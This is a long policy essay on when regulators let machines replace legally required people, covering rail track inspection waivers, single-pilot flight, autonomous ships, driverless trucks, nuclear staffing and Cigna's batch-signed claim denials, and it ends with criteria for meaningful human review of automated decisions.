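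BMWED has compiled the numbers that three railroads filed before they began operating under the waiver:

| Railroad | Defects found by machine | Geometry defects found by people | All defects found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 719 | 156 | 7,142 |
| Union Pacific | 35 | 16 | 645 |
| CSX | 60 | 0 | 252 |

The machines found more geometry defects at all three railroads, but at BNSF the ratio was less than 5 to 1, far below 200 to 1. If inspectors covered the track more often than the machines did, a ratio per mile would favor the machines more. BNSF's inspectors also found at least 42 serious geometry defects, while its machines found 10. This suggests that people are better at finding geometry defects than the industry's figures imply.

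The union prefers a ratio that favors human inspectors, who found more than 16 defects for every one found by a machine in the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern territory. This comparison is no fairer than the industry's, because it counts categories of defect that the machine can't measure. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) gives first-month totals of 3,573 defects found by people and 454 by machine, while the figures on the union's website add up to about 3,170 and 247. Whichever is right, people clearly find many defects that the machines don't. But a count gives a missing fastener the same weight as rails about to spread apart, so it can't show which method prevents more derailments.

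The strongest evidence for the machines is that defects fell during the test programs. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* cites an analysis by the railroad association's own research subsidiary, which found that the defect rate fell 92 percent, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. Part of that fall may come from testing more often. If 100 miles of track develop three defects a month, a monthly test finds three per 100 miles tested. Six tests a month, with quick repairs, find the same three defects over 600 miles, or 0.5 per 100. The track deteriorates as fast as before, but it is safer because each defect lasts for days instead of weeks.

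This is a good argument for running the machines frequently, but it doesn't show that fewer visual inspections are safe. Several railroads never reduced visual inspections below the normal frequency during the test programs. The FRA concluded only that the programs had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" from the machines.

### Why cut inspections at all?

Railroads have always been free to run as many geometry machines as they like. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) reports that Jared Cassity of SMART-TD made this the center of the union's objection. Cassity argued that since nothing stopped railroads from adding machines, the waiver's purpose must be to cut inspections and please shareholders.

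The railroads reply that fewer routine inspections would let them send inspectors where they are most useful, such as to switches, rail joints and places where a machine has found trouble. They also say inspectors would spend less time at risk of injury. Targeted checks could be a better use of a skilled inspector's time than driving past the same track in good condition twice a week. But the waiver doesn't require a railroad to use the saved hours this way, and a company under pressure to cut costs might employ fewer inspectors instead. Requiring railroads to report how they used the hours would show whether they had moved inspectors to this work.

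The FRA also gave railroads the option to collect data on their other claims, that the waiver leads to earlier detection, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. CSX declined, so its reports will do little to show whether these claims are true.

BMWED also objects that the waiver moves judgement from inspectors on the track to managers in the office. An inspector considers recent weather, traffic and several small faults together, while managers decide which of the machine's findings to deal with first. The waiver limits managers' discretion over geometry defects by setting deadlines, so the objection is stronger for problems still below the legal threshold.

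Congress may settle the dispute by restoring the second inspection. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require visual inspection twice a week on main lines of class 3 or higher, along with regular geometry tests. The House transportation committee added the amendment to the pending bill that also contains the crew-size requirement, according to APTA's *H.R. 8870, The BUILD America 250 Act Public Transportation Amendments Adopted* (2026).

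The amendment goes too far in one respect: it would bar a waiver of any federal railroad safety regulation if the alternative method fails to detect *all* the conditions that the FRA recognises as unsafe. No inspector could pass that test either, since people miss small changes in track geometry. A railroad might argue that weekly visits and monthly measurements should count as one method, but the wording doesn't clearly allow this. A more sensible test would be whether the new inspection programme as a whole detects dangerous faults at least as soon as the old one did.

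### The first months

Union Pacific started under the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF started in its southern territory a week later. CSX followed on July 1 with about 3,000 route miles, including most of its busy East Coast corridor. Norfolk Southern began in August.

BMWED says that three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious geometry defects in the first month, which the union treats as a warning sign. The limit was designed for this situation, and it worked as intended if Union Pacific went back to inspecting those routes twice a week. The untested track is harder to defend, because the railroads had no measurements there to replace the missed visits by inspectors. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles that its machines had not covered, and Union Pacific reported more than 100.

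Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the data filed before the change and about 610 in the first month after it. The small difference doesn't show that little was lost, because an inspector who comes half as often will still find most faults, only later. The number found each month would barely change even if the delay were dangerous. The important measure is how long each fault was there before someone found it, which the counts don't include.

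The derailments reported so far don't settle the question either. Union Pacific had three on its waiver lines in just over a month, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing their causes and the usual rate on those lines. Norfolk Southern had four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after its waiver took effect. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so fewer inspections can't explain them.

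Norfolk Southern's caution makes the experiment on its track safer but less useful as evidence. Union Pacific's *What data shows about modern track inspections and rail safety* likewise says that the company still inspects more often than the weekly minimum. The FRA warned in its decision that a railroad that doesn't reduce inspections can't show that reducing them is safe. The agency plans to consider further cuts after reviewing the first year. That review should exclude any line where inspectors kept coming twice a week, however few defects the machines found there.

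## How do aviation, shipping, trucking and nuclear power treat the required human?

A track inspector and a geometry machine can share a job because they look for different things, but regulators of aircraft, ships, trucks and reactors have had to decide whether the required person can be removed altogether. European aviation officials have refused for now, while American trucking officials have allowed it for one task. Shipping and nuclear regulators have written frameworks under which a company can argue for it.

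### Two pilots, one of them asleep

European rules require at least two pilots on jets and larger propeller airliners that fly on instruments or at night, which covers nearly every airline flight. The main American airline rules set the same minimum. The requirement combines a performance rule, since both pilots must be qualified to fly the aircraft, with a presence rule, since both must be at their stations for take-off and landing. In cruise, one may leave to use the toilet, and European guidance allows a short nap in the seat, as long as a qualified pilot stays at the controls.

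Long flights now carry three or four pilots, so that two can fly while the others rest. The industry has proposed *extended minimum crew operations*, in which these flights would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone for much of the cruise while the other slept. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, describes this as a way to stretch the limits on flying hours. It expects the industry's next step to be *single-pilot operations*, with one pilot for the whole flight.

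A flight with one pilot asleep would satisfy a rule that required only that two pilots be on board. Its safety would depend on what the second pilot contributes by being awake in the cockpit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of whether flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with a normal crew. For the study, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, examined workload, situational awareness and decision-making in simulated flights, both in normal conditions and when something failed. The study's final report concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is as safe, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacity, fatigue,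 drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking as risks that today's cockpits can't adequately control.

A rule of thumb in aviation medicine shows how good a replacement would have to be at dealing with incapacity. A pilot may fly with a yearly risk of sudden incapacity of up to 1 percent, or about one in a million per hour. The usual justification goes like this:

1. About a tenth of flying time is so critical that a collapse could cause a crash.
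2. The other pilot fails to recover from about 1 in 100 of those collapses.
3. So a collapse causes a crash about once in a billion flight hours (one in a million × 0.1 × 0.01).

If an aircraft has only one pilot, that pilot's collapse is dangerous at any time. To keep the risk at one in a billion, the machine that takes over must fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 collapses. An airline with a thousand ten-hour flights a day would expect three or four collapses a year, so it would need centuries of service to check that failure rate directly. Some small aircraft already carry a system that lands them if the pilot collapses, but landing a large jet at a busy airport is harder.

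If the pilot on duty collapsed while a second pilot slept on board, the machine would have to detect the collapse and wake the second pilot, but it wouldn't have to land the aircraft. Drowsiness is harder to detect, because a drowsy pilot may still press a button when an alarm sounds. A lone pilot watching an autopilot that rarely fails in the middle of the night is also doing the kind of monitoring in which Mackworth's subjects missed signals after half an hour.

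EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4*, part of the same study, examines how long pilots stay groggy after waking. An airliner covers about 15 kilometres a minute, so if a pilot needs five minutes to wake up, reach the cockpit and understand a problem, the aircraft will have flown about 75 kilometres since the problem began.

The lone pilot's workload is highest during those minutes. Two pilots normally divide an emergency, with one flying while the other works through the checklist and talks to air traffic control. The second pilot may also notice if the first is about to shut down the wrong engine. This check can fail, as it did in 1989, when a British Midland crew of two shut down the wrong engine and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth in England.

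Workload measurements also don't capture the second pilot's role in guarding against the first. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended that two crew members always be in the cockpit, although it later let airlines decide. Flying with one pilot in cruise would routinely leave that pilot alone in the cockpit, which is the situation the co-pilot exploited.

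EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* found that reduced crews couldn't be shown to be as safe as two pilots, not that they would have more accidents. The report carries a notice that it expresses the opinion of the outside organisation that did the work, but EASA has acted on it. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider only after manufacturers develop and test "smart cockpits" that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide an automatic backup. Pilots' unions welcomed the decision. Unions have jobs at stake and airlines have wages to save, so it helps that the study came from a research institute, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The two-pilot minimum was still in force in December 2026.

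### A lookout by sight and hearing

The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". They place this duty on the vessel and don't mention a person, though the drafters almost certainly assumed one. A separate convention on seafarers' training requires a lookout who can give the task full attention. It lets the officer on watch be the sole lookout only in daylight, in safe conditions and with help immediately available. Together, these rules set a performance standard that, on a traditional ship, also requires someone on the bridge.

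The lookout protects people whom the ship's instruments may miss, such as the crew of a small wooden boat that barely shows up on radar. But Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in its *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004), found that about two thirds of the vessels in the collisions it studied weren't keeping a proper lookout. That figure leaves out collisions that lookouts prevented, but it means that a camera has to be compared with real lookouts, some of whom are tired or doing paperwork.

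It is unclear whether cameras and microphones satisfy the rule. Someone ashore who watches live video is using sight, at least in an ordinary sense. If software analyses the images and nobody watches, the ship's owner faces the question of whether a computer can "see", which also arose with Google's car.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets shipping rules, has written a code for ships run by remote control or by software. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), IMO committees began reviewing their rules for this purpose in 2018. In the code's text, included in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), IMO acknowledges that it developed its earlier rules assuming every ship would have a minimum crew on board. So some of the existing requirements for a human at sea are accidental,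 like the requirement that a truck driver set out warning triangles.

The code deals with this by dividing the crew's work into functions. It defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, and a ship's certificate must come with a summary of who or what does each task. Software could therefore navigate a ship in the open ocean, a remote operator could take over near the coast, and a crew could board to moor it. The code covers each automated function even if people on board do everything else.

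A shipowner seeks approval from the country where the ship is registered:

1. The owner describes how the ship will operate, assesses the risks and sets the conditions in which it can run safely. The owner must also define a *fallback state*, which the ship enters if it can no longer stay within those conditions.
2. Engineers test the individual systems, using simulation where it applies. The country may then issue a provisional certificate for trials in a set area and period.
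3. After full-scale tests, the ship can receive a full certificate. Each remote operations centre needs its own certificate for every ship it controls.

Inspectors return every year and after a major software change that may affect the system. The certificates lapse if the ship moves to another country's register. This is much closer to how regulators treat engines than sailors. It also accounts for a difference between software and sailors, since an update can change how a whole fleet behaves overnight.

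The required standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". As with American train crews, the comparison is hard to make, because a conventional ship might have an alert officer and a separate lookout, or one exhausted officer alone at night.

PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the code requires human oversight and control of automated functions. It also reports that the master may work from ashore, rather than aboard, but keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times.

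Rescue at sea is harder to automate. The law of the sea requires a master to help people in danger if the ship can do so without serious risk. The code has a chapter on search and rescue, but a ship with nobody aboard can't easily lift an injured sailor out of the water. It can relay a distress call, stay nearby and perhaps release a raft. If crewless ships became common on remote routes, people in trouble there would have fewer potential rescuers, however well the ships navigated.

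The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but governments don't have to apply it. According to gCaptain, it covers cargo ships and leaves open how to treat passenger ships. The IMO committee was due to begin planning a trial phase in December 2026. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Until then, the collision regulations bind every ship, and a voluntary code can't change their requirements on sight and hearing.

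### Getting out of the truck

The American duty to put out warning devices is a performance rule with the narrow purpose of warning approaching traffic. On a two-way road, one triangle goes about 100 feet in front of the truck and another about 100 feet behind, according to Land Line. Near a bend or the top of a hill, one goes up to 500 feet away, which gives the next driver about five more seconds of warning at 65 miles per hour.

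Cruz lists the conditions of the five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing amber lights instead:

- The lights must flash forwards and backwards, meet a brightness standard and have backup power.
- They must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, alongside the ordinary hazard lights.
- The truck can't carry passengers or hazardous materials, and can use the exemption only where the company has validated its driving system.
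- The company must report every year, and must tell the FMCSA within five days about certain crashes near a stopped truck.

Several of these conditions answer earlier objections. The FMCSA refused the first request in 2024 partly because the proposal lacked controls for monitoring safety. Aurora sued, then said it would drop the case after receiving its first waiver, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. In comments that CDLLife collected, the owner of a small dump-truck fleet argued that triangles need no power and stay visible after a total electrical failure. Backup power for the beacons reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Opponents tend to overlook that the beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time a driver has to place triangles.

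The conditions do not fully solve the problem of the bend. A company could program its trucks to avoid stopping just beyond a bend, but a truck with a burst tyre or a dead engine may have to stop there.

The exemption could eventually produce the evidence that was missing when the FMCSA granted it. Aurora told the FMCSA in April 2026 that it had 109 trucks and expected thousands within five years. If 2,000 trucks each stopped as often as the 34 in its first waiver did, their beacons would run for more than 2,000 hours a year instead of about 40. But the crash reports would be of little use without a comparable crash rate for trucks that use triangles, so the agency should collect that rate too.

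Aurora also suggested extending the exemption to ordinary trucks with human drivers, but the FMCSA didn't do so. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the beacons are at least as safe. If they are, hundreds of thousands of drivers are still walking along highway shoulders for no benefit. The best defence is that the agency can supervise a few companies with new trucks more easily than it can check the lights and backup power on every old truck. That justifies a delay, during which the agency could test beacons on ordinary trucks.

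The exemption removes one obstacle to driverless trucks but does not settle what else a driver is needed for. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the US Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy includes plans for interstate freight corridors and regulations written for driverless trucks.

### Operators at the controls

The traditional American rule for nuclear power is the strictest of the four, and it requires a qualified person to be present, do the work and exercise judgement. Whenever a power reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at its controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. A plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed people on each shift, two of them senior. Only licence holders, and trainees under their supervision, may move the controls that change the reactor's power. To get a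 licence, an operator must pass medical and written examinations and a practical test.

Reactor operators are there to keep the reactor stable and to respond if something breaks, but they can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically after a valve stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required more senior staff in control rooms. That was a reasonable response to poor human judgement, but a reactor design that didn't depend on that judgement would have been better.

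The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia can cool themselves for 72 hours after an accident without any action by the operators. The older rules still require licensed people at the controls because they don't vary with the reactor's design, though a company could ask for an exemption. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by the reactor designer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room.

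Part 53, a new framework in the NRC's regulations, makes such changes part of the ordinary licensing process. It is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. A company can change the staffing in two ways. It can propose its own number of licensed operators and support that number with analysis, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. Or it can build what the NRC calls a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*, which Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* defines as a plant whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident.

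A self-reliant plant still has operators, but they hold a *general licence*, which the regulation itself grants to anyone who meets its conditions. Because the NRC doesn't license each operator, the plant's owner must do more to ensure they are competent. American metal mines have similar freedom to choose their own examiners. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC also envisions smaller crews and remote operation under Part 53.

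For this proof, the company has to show that nobody needs to handle accidents, for example because a small core loses heat to its surroundings fast enough that it can't overheat. An equivalence test would instead require it to show that a computer handles accidents as well as an operator would. Platform doors similarly remove the need for a metro driver to keep a lookout at the platform. Engineers can check a claim about heat with calculations and experiments, without knowing how often human operators fail.

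The analysis covers only the accidents that somebody thought of, and an operator might override a safety feature that would have worked, as happened at Three Mile Island. A convincing application would therefore show that the reactor stays safe when its operators make mistakes, as well as when they are absent.

### Which functions regulators hand over

The four industries handle the same human functions in different ways:

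| Function | Who may do it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning traffic about a stopped truck | A machine, on approved driverless trucks |
| Watching for other ships | A person; on approved automated ships, perhaps cameras or software, if the collision regulations allow it |
| Limiting a reactor accident | The plant's own design, if analysis shows that no human action is needed |
| Taking over from a pilot who collapses | Another pilot |
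| Catching a colleague's mistake | Another pilot; machines can assist |
| Helping injured strangers | Mostly people on the spot, with no full replacement |
| Answering for how a ship is run | The master, who may be ashore |

Regulators have been most willing to let machines take over functions whose results can be specified precisely. For example, a light must flash amber at a certain brightness, and a reactor core must stay below a certain temperature. Regulators have been least willing to automate the task of noticing that something has gone wrong with another person, which nobody has managed to write as a specification.

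Whether a machine can reach a safe condition by itself explains the differences between these industries better than the size of the possible disaster does. A reactor accident can do far more damage than an airliner crash, yet the NRC will consider a plant that needs no human action in an accident, while EASA won't yet let one pilot sleep. Some reactors can shut down and cool without help. A truck can usually pull over, though it may then be a hazard to others. A ship can stop, but it may drift towards rocks. An airliner has to keep flying until somebody or something lands it.

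Regulators have also been more cautious about people who haven't agreed to the risk. The trucking exemption excludes passengers and hazardous cargo, and the shipping code covers only cargo ships. These limits protect passengers better than they protect people outside the vehicle or ship, such as a motorist coming round a bend or a fisherman in a small boat.

Where the person's job was to help others, regulators have mostly replaced only the help that the law explicitly required. The beacon conditions cover warning lights in detail, but not the help a driver might have given an injured motorist, because the triangle rule did not require it. The shipping code has to address rescue at sea because the law explicitly makes it a duty.

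## When does a person's approval count as that person's decision?

Shipping and nuclear regulators have written down which functions software, or a reactor's own design, may take over. A machine can also take over a decision without any change in the law if the person the law requires approves whatever the machine produces.

Many American states require a doctor to make the final call before a health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a news organisation, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled that requirement with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis":

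1. A doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with codes for the patient's diagnosis and for the test or treatment.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denials electronically without opening the patients' files.

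Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said that Cigna had previously paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. The expense of a doctor's time had protected patients from having these claims refused. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. It expected to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim, which is less than the few hundred dollars an ordinary denial could cost to process. Muney argued that everyone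 gains when insurers refuse unneeded care, which is a fair argument if the refusals are correct.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes much of this. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that the system pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code or appeal, and providers in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for it. Cigna also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI. Cigna's lawyers said in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that medical directors review the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another one.

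These points limit the harm, which is usually an unexpected bill rather than a missed operation, but they don't show that a doctor judged each claim. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter either, because a fixed list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a neural network can.

Cigna's best defence is that doctors can decide on a rule instead of on each patient. If they conclude that a vitamin D test is pointless without certain diagnoses, applying that conclusion to a thousand claims takes little further judgement, and 1.2 seconds may be enough. But this works only if the codes contain everything relevant. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 test confirmed it, and Cigna refused to pay. Individual review can fail too. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency,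 which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older and disabled people, appealed about a fifth of refused requests for advance approval and won about 80 percent of those appeals, according to congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who give up, so this doesn't mean 80 percent of all refusals were wrong.

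### Pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used an algorithm called PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision just because a medical director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

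At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so Drozd didn't find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna produced unrebutted evidence that the system had never reviewed their claims.

Federal law overrides many state rules on employee health plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's requirement that a licensed professional decide what is medically necessary falls within this exception because it limits the bargains that insurers can offer. Californians therefore can't choose a cheaper policy that leaves that decision to someone or something else. If the doctor only pushes a button, customers don't get the medical judgement they think they have paid for.

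The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. One of the three plaintiffs with surviving complaints about PxDx left in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can cover a larger group of patients. The court had earlier set a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that a suit over another insurer's algorithm, UnitedHealth's nH Predict, has also survived a major challenge.

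### California's law on medical denials

Under the California rule in the Cigna case, only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may refuse or change a request for care because the care is medically unnecessary. The rule doesn't specify how the professional must decide. A newer law, Senate Bill 1120, has specified this since January 1, 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

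*California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional responsible for the decision must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's medical history. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by describing its system as simple sorting. It also covers reviews after treatment. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

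This requirement is much harder to satisfy with a batch signature, but it leaves gaps. The law sets maximum times for a decision, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum. An insurer might also argue that a patient's history isn't "applicable" to a cheap blood test.

The law is unclear about whether software may approve treatment. Its ban on software covers refusals, delays and changes, which suggests that automatic approvals are allowed. That would be sensible, since wasting money on a wrong approval is less serious than leaving someone untreated. But the law's next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional. Read literally, that might also forbid automatic approvals, which would slow payments without protecting patients.

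### European and Australian tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that another law authorises. In guidance revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid the rule by adding an employee's token approval. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

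The EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a credit score in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and a lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could lose their protection, because the agency hadn't refused the loan and the lender couldn't explain the score.

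This test rightly depends on who or what determines the result, but influence is difficult to measure. A loan officer who thinks carefully and agrees with a good scoring system 97 times in 100 has the same record as one who agrees 97 times without thinking. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine the cases in which the score was wrong.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit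 scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how requiring a human decision can hurt the person it might seem to protect. A tax officer entered information into a computer template, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000, which it said included interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and said it had never decided to waive it.

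Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, as well as some outward sign of it. The officer hadn't reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so there was no decision to enforce. Judge Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as governments automate more of their work.

Kerr's view seems fairer, because a taxpayer can't see what an official was thinking and the tax office controlled the template. The majority's approach does protect the public from the risk that a software fault could cancel thousands of debts overnight. A better rule would require a real human decision before an agency uses certain powers against someone, but wouldn't let the agency back out of its own letter by proving that no official had considered it.

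### Letting the machine decide openly

A government can also avoid nominal oversight by giving the machine permission to decide. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state did this through an agreement much like a waiver. The conditions included these:

- The system can only renew prescriptions, for about 190 common drugs. Controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers are excluded.
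- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone in that class.
- The system passes doubtful cases to a doctor.
- The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

In Doctronic's best-known result, which came before the trial, its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but renewing a prescription is a different task from urgent care. The main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

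The first 250 reviews test the right task, but they are too few to rule out uncommon mistakes. Even if doctors found no serious errors in them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Doctors should therefore keep checking a random sample of renewals after the system starts working alone. Utah should also compare the system's errors with those in ordinary renewals, since a busy doctor may approve a renewal without much thought.

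California wouldn't allow this arrangement. Only a natural person may practise medicine there, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). An official advisory quoted in PPC Land's *California requires licensed physicians to supervise AI use in healthcare* also rules out delegating the practice of medicine to AI.

Utah's approach has an advantage even for someone who thinks the machine isn't ready. Everybody knows the machine is deciding, so regulators can test it, limit it and count its mistakes. When a doctor signs a machine's decisions in bulk, the records show them as the doctor's, so there seems to be no machine to test.

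### Five things a reviewer needs

An approval is a person's own decision only if that person's judgement could have changed the result. Suppose a reviewer receives a valid insurance claim that the machine has wrongly marked for refusal. The reviewer can correct the mistake only with all of the following:

1. **Information.** The reviewer can see the facts that reveal the mistake, not just the machine's answer.
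2. **Time.** They can examine those facts before the next case arrives.
3. **Competence.** They understand what the facts mean and how the machine tends to fail.
4. **Power to say no.** They can reject the machine's answer without getting permission from someone who wants it accepted.
5. **Protection.** They won't lose pay or their job for rejecting it, or for working slowly enough to check.

If any one of the five is missing, the wrong refusal will probably stand. In the Cigna case, the doctors were qualified and could apparently reject a denial, so the dispute is mostly about whether they had enough information and time.

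Protection and time are closely connected. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. She read patients' records and medical studies before refusing care, and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. A nurse once listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would have led to a refusal, but Day noticed and corrected the mistake. This is one doctor's account, and it concerns cases that nurses had screened rather than PxDx batches. But if it is accurate, Day had the competence and authority to catch errors, and risked her job by taking the time to use them.

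Existing laws cover some of the five conditions better than others:

| | Information | Minimum time | Competence | Power to say no | Protection for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | No | Yes | Implied | No |
| EU guidance on Article 22 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These tests don't require that employees be protected if they refuse approval, though other laws may protect them. A California bill, AB 1979, would come closer to requiring this. According to the Medical Board of California, the bill's July 2026 version would require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps so that professionals can exercise independent judgement when software informs care. A nurses' union sponsored the bill, and many hospital and business groups opposed it or asked for changes.

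A regulator could check whether a reviewer's workload leaves enough time for proper review. If a proper review takes six minutes on average, a reviewer can do 70 in a seven-hour day. If a company assigns 700, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each, and the regulator can work this out from staffing records. A fixed minimum time for every case would be crude, because some cases are easy.

The five conditions give a person the chance to decide, but don't ensure that they take it. A company therefore also needs evidence that reviewers check the machine's work, such as test results showing that they catch planted mistakes. A low refusal rate isn't enough to show that reviewers aren't checking, because a careful reviewer will rarely refuse if the machine is rarely wrong.

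Real review of every small claim may cost too much, as companies will object. That would be a reason to ask lawmakers for permission to automate, as Doctronic did in Utah, but it wouldn't justify telling patients that a doctor decided their claims.

### An examiner signs a report that AI wrote

Suppose a coal mine's AI system drafts the preshift examination record from gas readings, camera images and the last shift's report. The draft lists 40 places, each marked "no hazards found", and the certified examiner has to sign it.

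If the examiner reads and signs the draft in an office, the approval fails because the examiner lacks necessary information. The draft can't show a loose roof that the cameras missed. Staying in the office also breaks the American rule that an examiner must visit the workings, so even a perfect draft wouldn't make the examination lawful.

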